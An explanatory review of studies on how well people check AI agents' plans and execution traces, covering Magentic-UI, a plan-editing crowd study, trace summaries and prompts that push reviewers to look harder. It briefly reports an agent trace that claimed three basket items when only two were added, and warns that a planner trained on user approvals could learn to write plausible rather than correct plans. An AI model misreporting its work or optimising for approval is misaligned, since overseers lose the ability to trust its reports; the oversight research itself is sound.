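*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, writes code and handles files. Its plan is a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the software agent that will carry it out. If a user wants a charger for her Surface laptop, the plan might be to look on Amazon. If she knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger, she can rewrite that step or type the correction into the chat. The system then updates the plan for her to review, and this repeats until she accepts it. *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar, earlier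 plan editor for scientists, who divide the steps between themselves and an agent.

The user can pause Magentic-UI at any time and take over its browser. If the plan stops working, the system writes a new one and asks her to approve it. It also asks for approval before actions she couldn't undo. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. In less clear cases, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

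A language model carries out the accepted plan, so a user's edits don't always take effect. In a trial with 12 people, four said the system followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it had not applied their changes.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system on 162 questions with a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written plan for each question. The system answered 30.3% of the questions correctly on its own and 51.9% with this help. But the simulated user also helped when the system got stuck, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, so reviewing the plan accounts for only part of the gain. Unlike real users, it also had a correct plan to compare with the system's.

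### When editing helped and when it hurt

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people do without that advantage. In the study, 248 crowd workers completed six everyday tasks with an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The assistant acted in a simulation, so no real money changed hands. Everyone started from the same six plans, three perfect and three flawed.

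The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group left everything to the assistant, one could edit the plans, one supervised the execution, and one did both. Editors could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Supervisors saw each action before the assistant took it and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. Nobody could return to the plan once execution had started. Participants earned a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

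The table shows the researchers' ratings of the plans, from 1 to 5, and the share of correct results in each group. The two ratings of edited plans are for the group that only edited and the group that did both.

| Task | Original plan | Edited plan | Correct: no involvement | Correct: supervised only | Correct: edited only | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
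| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing made the plans significantly worse in four of the six tasks, including all three that started with a perfect plan. It also significantly reduced correct results in the alarm task, where the user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday except Thursday, and at 8 in the evening on Thursday. This may be partly because participants deleted details that the assistant needed to fill in its actions. They used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined, and some complained that the plans were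 too detailed.

Editing clearly helped only in the currency task, where the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and convert 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, and the assistant left one out because it turned each step into a single action. Splitting the step would have fixed this. The tutorial had covered such errors, but only about 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan got the right result. None of the participants who only supervised the execution did, because they couldn't add the missing step.

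Across the whole study, about a third of the perfect plans still led to wrong results. For the trip to Japan, the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervision raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, so most supervisors failed to correct the choice.

The four groups' average results did not differ significantly, but the groups that did more reported a heavier workload. Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and made participants less confident in the plans. The researchers paid the people who did both jobs for ten minutes beyond the expected 30.

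### Plans that look right

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, trust was 87% for both flawed and perfect plans, calculated from the published figures. He and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if someone trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups were right about half the time, so being able to edit a plan did not make people better at judging it.

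This measure is harsh in some cases and lenient in others. The flawed credit card plan gave the right result 78% of the time without help, so trusting it was reasonable. The perfect plan for Japan nearly always failed without supervision, but trusting it counted as correct. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust. It never worked unedited, yet 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

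He and colleagues suspect that the plans were convincing because they had a clear structure and covered most of each request. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". Participants who knew automatic assistants better were slightly worse at judging whether the results were correct.

Whether editing is worthwhile also depends on how often plans are flawed. Let $f$ be the share of flawed plans, $r$ the share of those that users repair, and $d$ the share of sound plans that they spoil. Editing then changes the share of sound plans by

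$$f r - (1-f)\,d$$

This is positive only if $f > d/(r+d)$. Suppose users repair 12% of flawed plans, about the success rate in the currency task, and spoil 5% of sound ones. Editing then helps only if more than 29% of the plans are flawed. If 10% are flawed, users who check 1,000 plans will repair 12 and spoil 45. Newer models probably write better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so users have fewer errors to repair and more sound plans to spoil.

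The formula counts every plan as right or wrong for everyone, but people also edit plans to suit themselves. Participants in the Magentic-UI trial mostly edited plans to add preferences the system could not have known. These edits can be useful no matter how good the planner is.

### Checking a record of the work

Users can also check an assistant's steps after it has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people do this with Magentic-UI's trace, a record of its plan, actions and screenshots. It first analysed what appear to be the same 12 sessions as in the Magentic-UI trial. Participants working with the system got a pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of tuna appetisers wrong in five of ten, and the savings from annual aquarium passes wrong in ten of twelve. In the failed pizza order, the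 trace listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the basket had only two.

In a second study, 12 people judged answers using three different summaries. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary of the task's specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the system had followed a "reasonable" process. A good-looking plan can therefore make poor execution harder to notice.

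Written reasoning can have a similar effect, even setting aside whether it reflects what produced the answer. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that the AI lacked, and the researchers told them so. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only its answer and about 81% when they also saw its reasoning. Longer reasoning was no more persuasive than brief reasoning.

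*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's conclusion were less likely to notice flaws in its reasoning. Omissions were the hardest errors to detect. This is a particular problem for plans, because readers can't notice a missing step unless they know what a good plan would contain.

People also seldom edit reasoning unless something prompts them to. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) had 16 people consider everyday moral dilemmas with DeepSeek-R1. They could edit its reasoning as plain text or as a tree of topics with questions for the user. The tree raised their sense of control from 4.2 to 5.8 out of 7, but they rarely changed anything except in response to those questions. The tree did not significantly increase their satisfaction with the answer or their caution in reading it. Seven participants became more cautious. Another seven became less cautious, and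 some of these trusted the answer more because they had worked on the reasoning themselves.

### One plan or thousands

A developer with logs has a much easier job than these users. Suppose an assistant's planner mistakenly combines two payments in one step in 1% of its plans. A developer with 20,000 logged plans has about 200 examples of the error and can see which customers complained afterwards. She can compare the faulty plans with sound ones, change the planner, and rerun old conversations to check for new errors.

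A user who asks for one plan a week would see this fault about once every two years. By then she would have approved about 100 sound plans and might reasonably have stopped reading them closely. She also has to judge the plan before she knows the result, often while trying to get something else done. Even if she finds the fault, her correction fixes only her own payment.

A user's approvals are also poor evidence for the developer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, found that they adjusted their oversight according to factors including risk, trust and time pressure. It warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A developer who trained a planner to produce plans that users accept might therefore teach it to write plausible plans instead of correct ones.

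### Ways to make people look harder

In their third study, also with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the system had made. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster than with the original trace, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the system was right. These figures are rough because the study was so small, but they suggest that a clearer display can increase users' confidence without making them more accurate.

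Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested ways to make people think about a plan before giving a final verdict. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error, such as a missing step in a plan for reorganising council minutes. One group had to name an assumption behind a step, another had to say what would happen if a key step failed, a third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

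People who named an assumption accepted the fewest flawed plans, significantly fewer than the group that answered the what-if question but not significantly fewer than the control group. The prompts did not significantly affect workload. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful, although the group that answered it accepted the most flawed plans, so a designer who relied on user ratings would have chosen the wrong prompt.

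The paper also has an unresolved contradiction. A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, ranks the four groups' accuracy in exactly the opposite order and reverses which tasks were harder. The researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, but as published, the results only weakly support either prompt.

Changing the format of written reasoning has produced mixed results. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested interactive versions of solutions to maths problems on 125 people and found that the interactive versions significantly improved performance. In *ReTrace* (2025), participants got 17 of 18 judgements right with plain reasoning text and 16 or 17 with two visual versions, but the questions were too easy to leave much room for improvement. *Improving LLM Interpretability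 with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divided reasoning into self-contained steps, which users rated as more useful and easier to use, though these ratings don't show that people caught more errors.

Another remedy is to present the case for and against an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that when people saw the model's reasoning, 41.9% of the answers they judged correct were wrong. The share was 43.6% when they saw a summary of the reasoning, and lowest when they saw an explanation of the answer's strengths and weaknesses. For a plan, the accept button could appear next to a list of the most likely ways the plan could fail.

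He and colleagues suggest that, while the user is still editing, each step should appear beside the action the assistant would take for it. In the currency task, she would then have seen one transaction where she had asked for two. They did not test this, and she could still overlook the mismatch. Software could catch this fault more reliably by checking for steps that contain two actions and splitting them before she sees the plan. The assistant could then ask her only about things software can't check, such as whether she wants to exchange the full 10,000 euros today.
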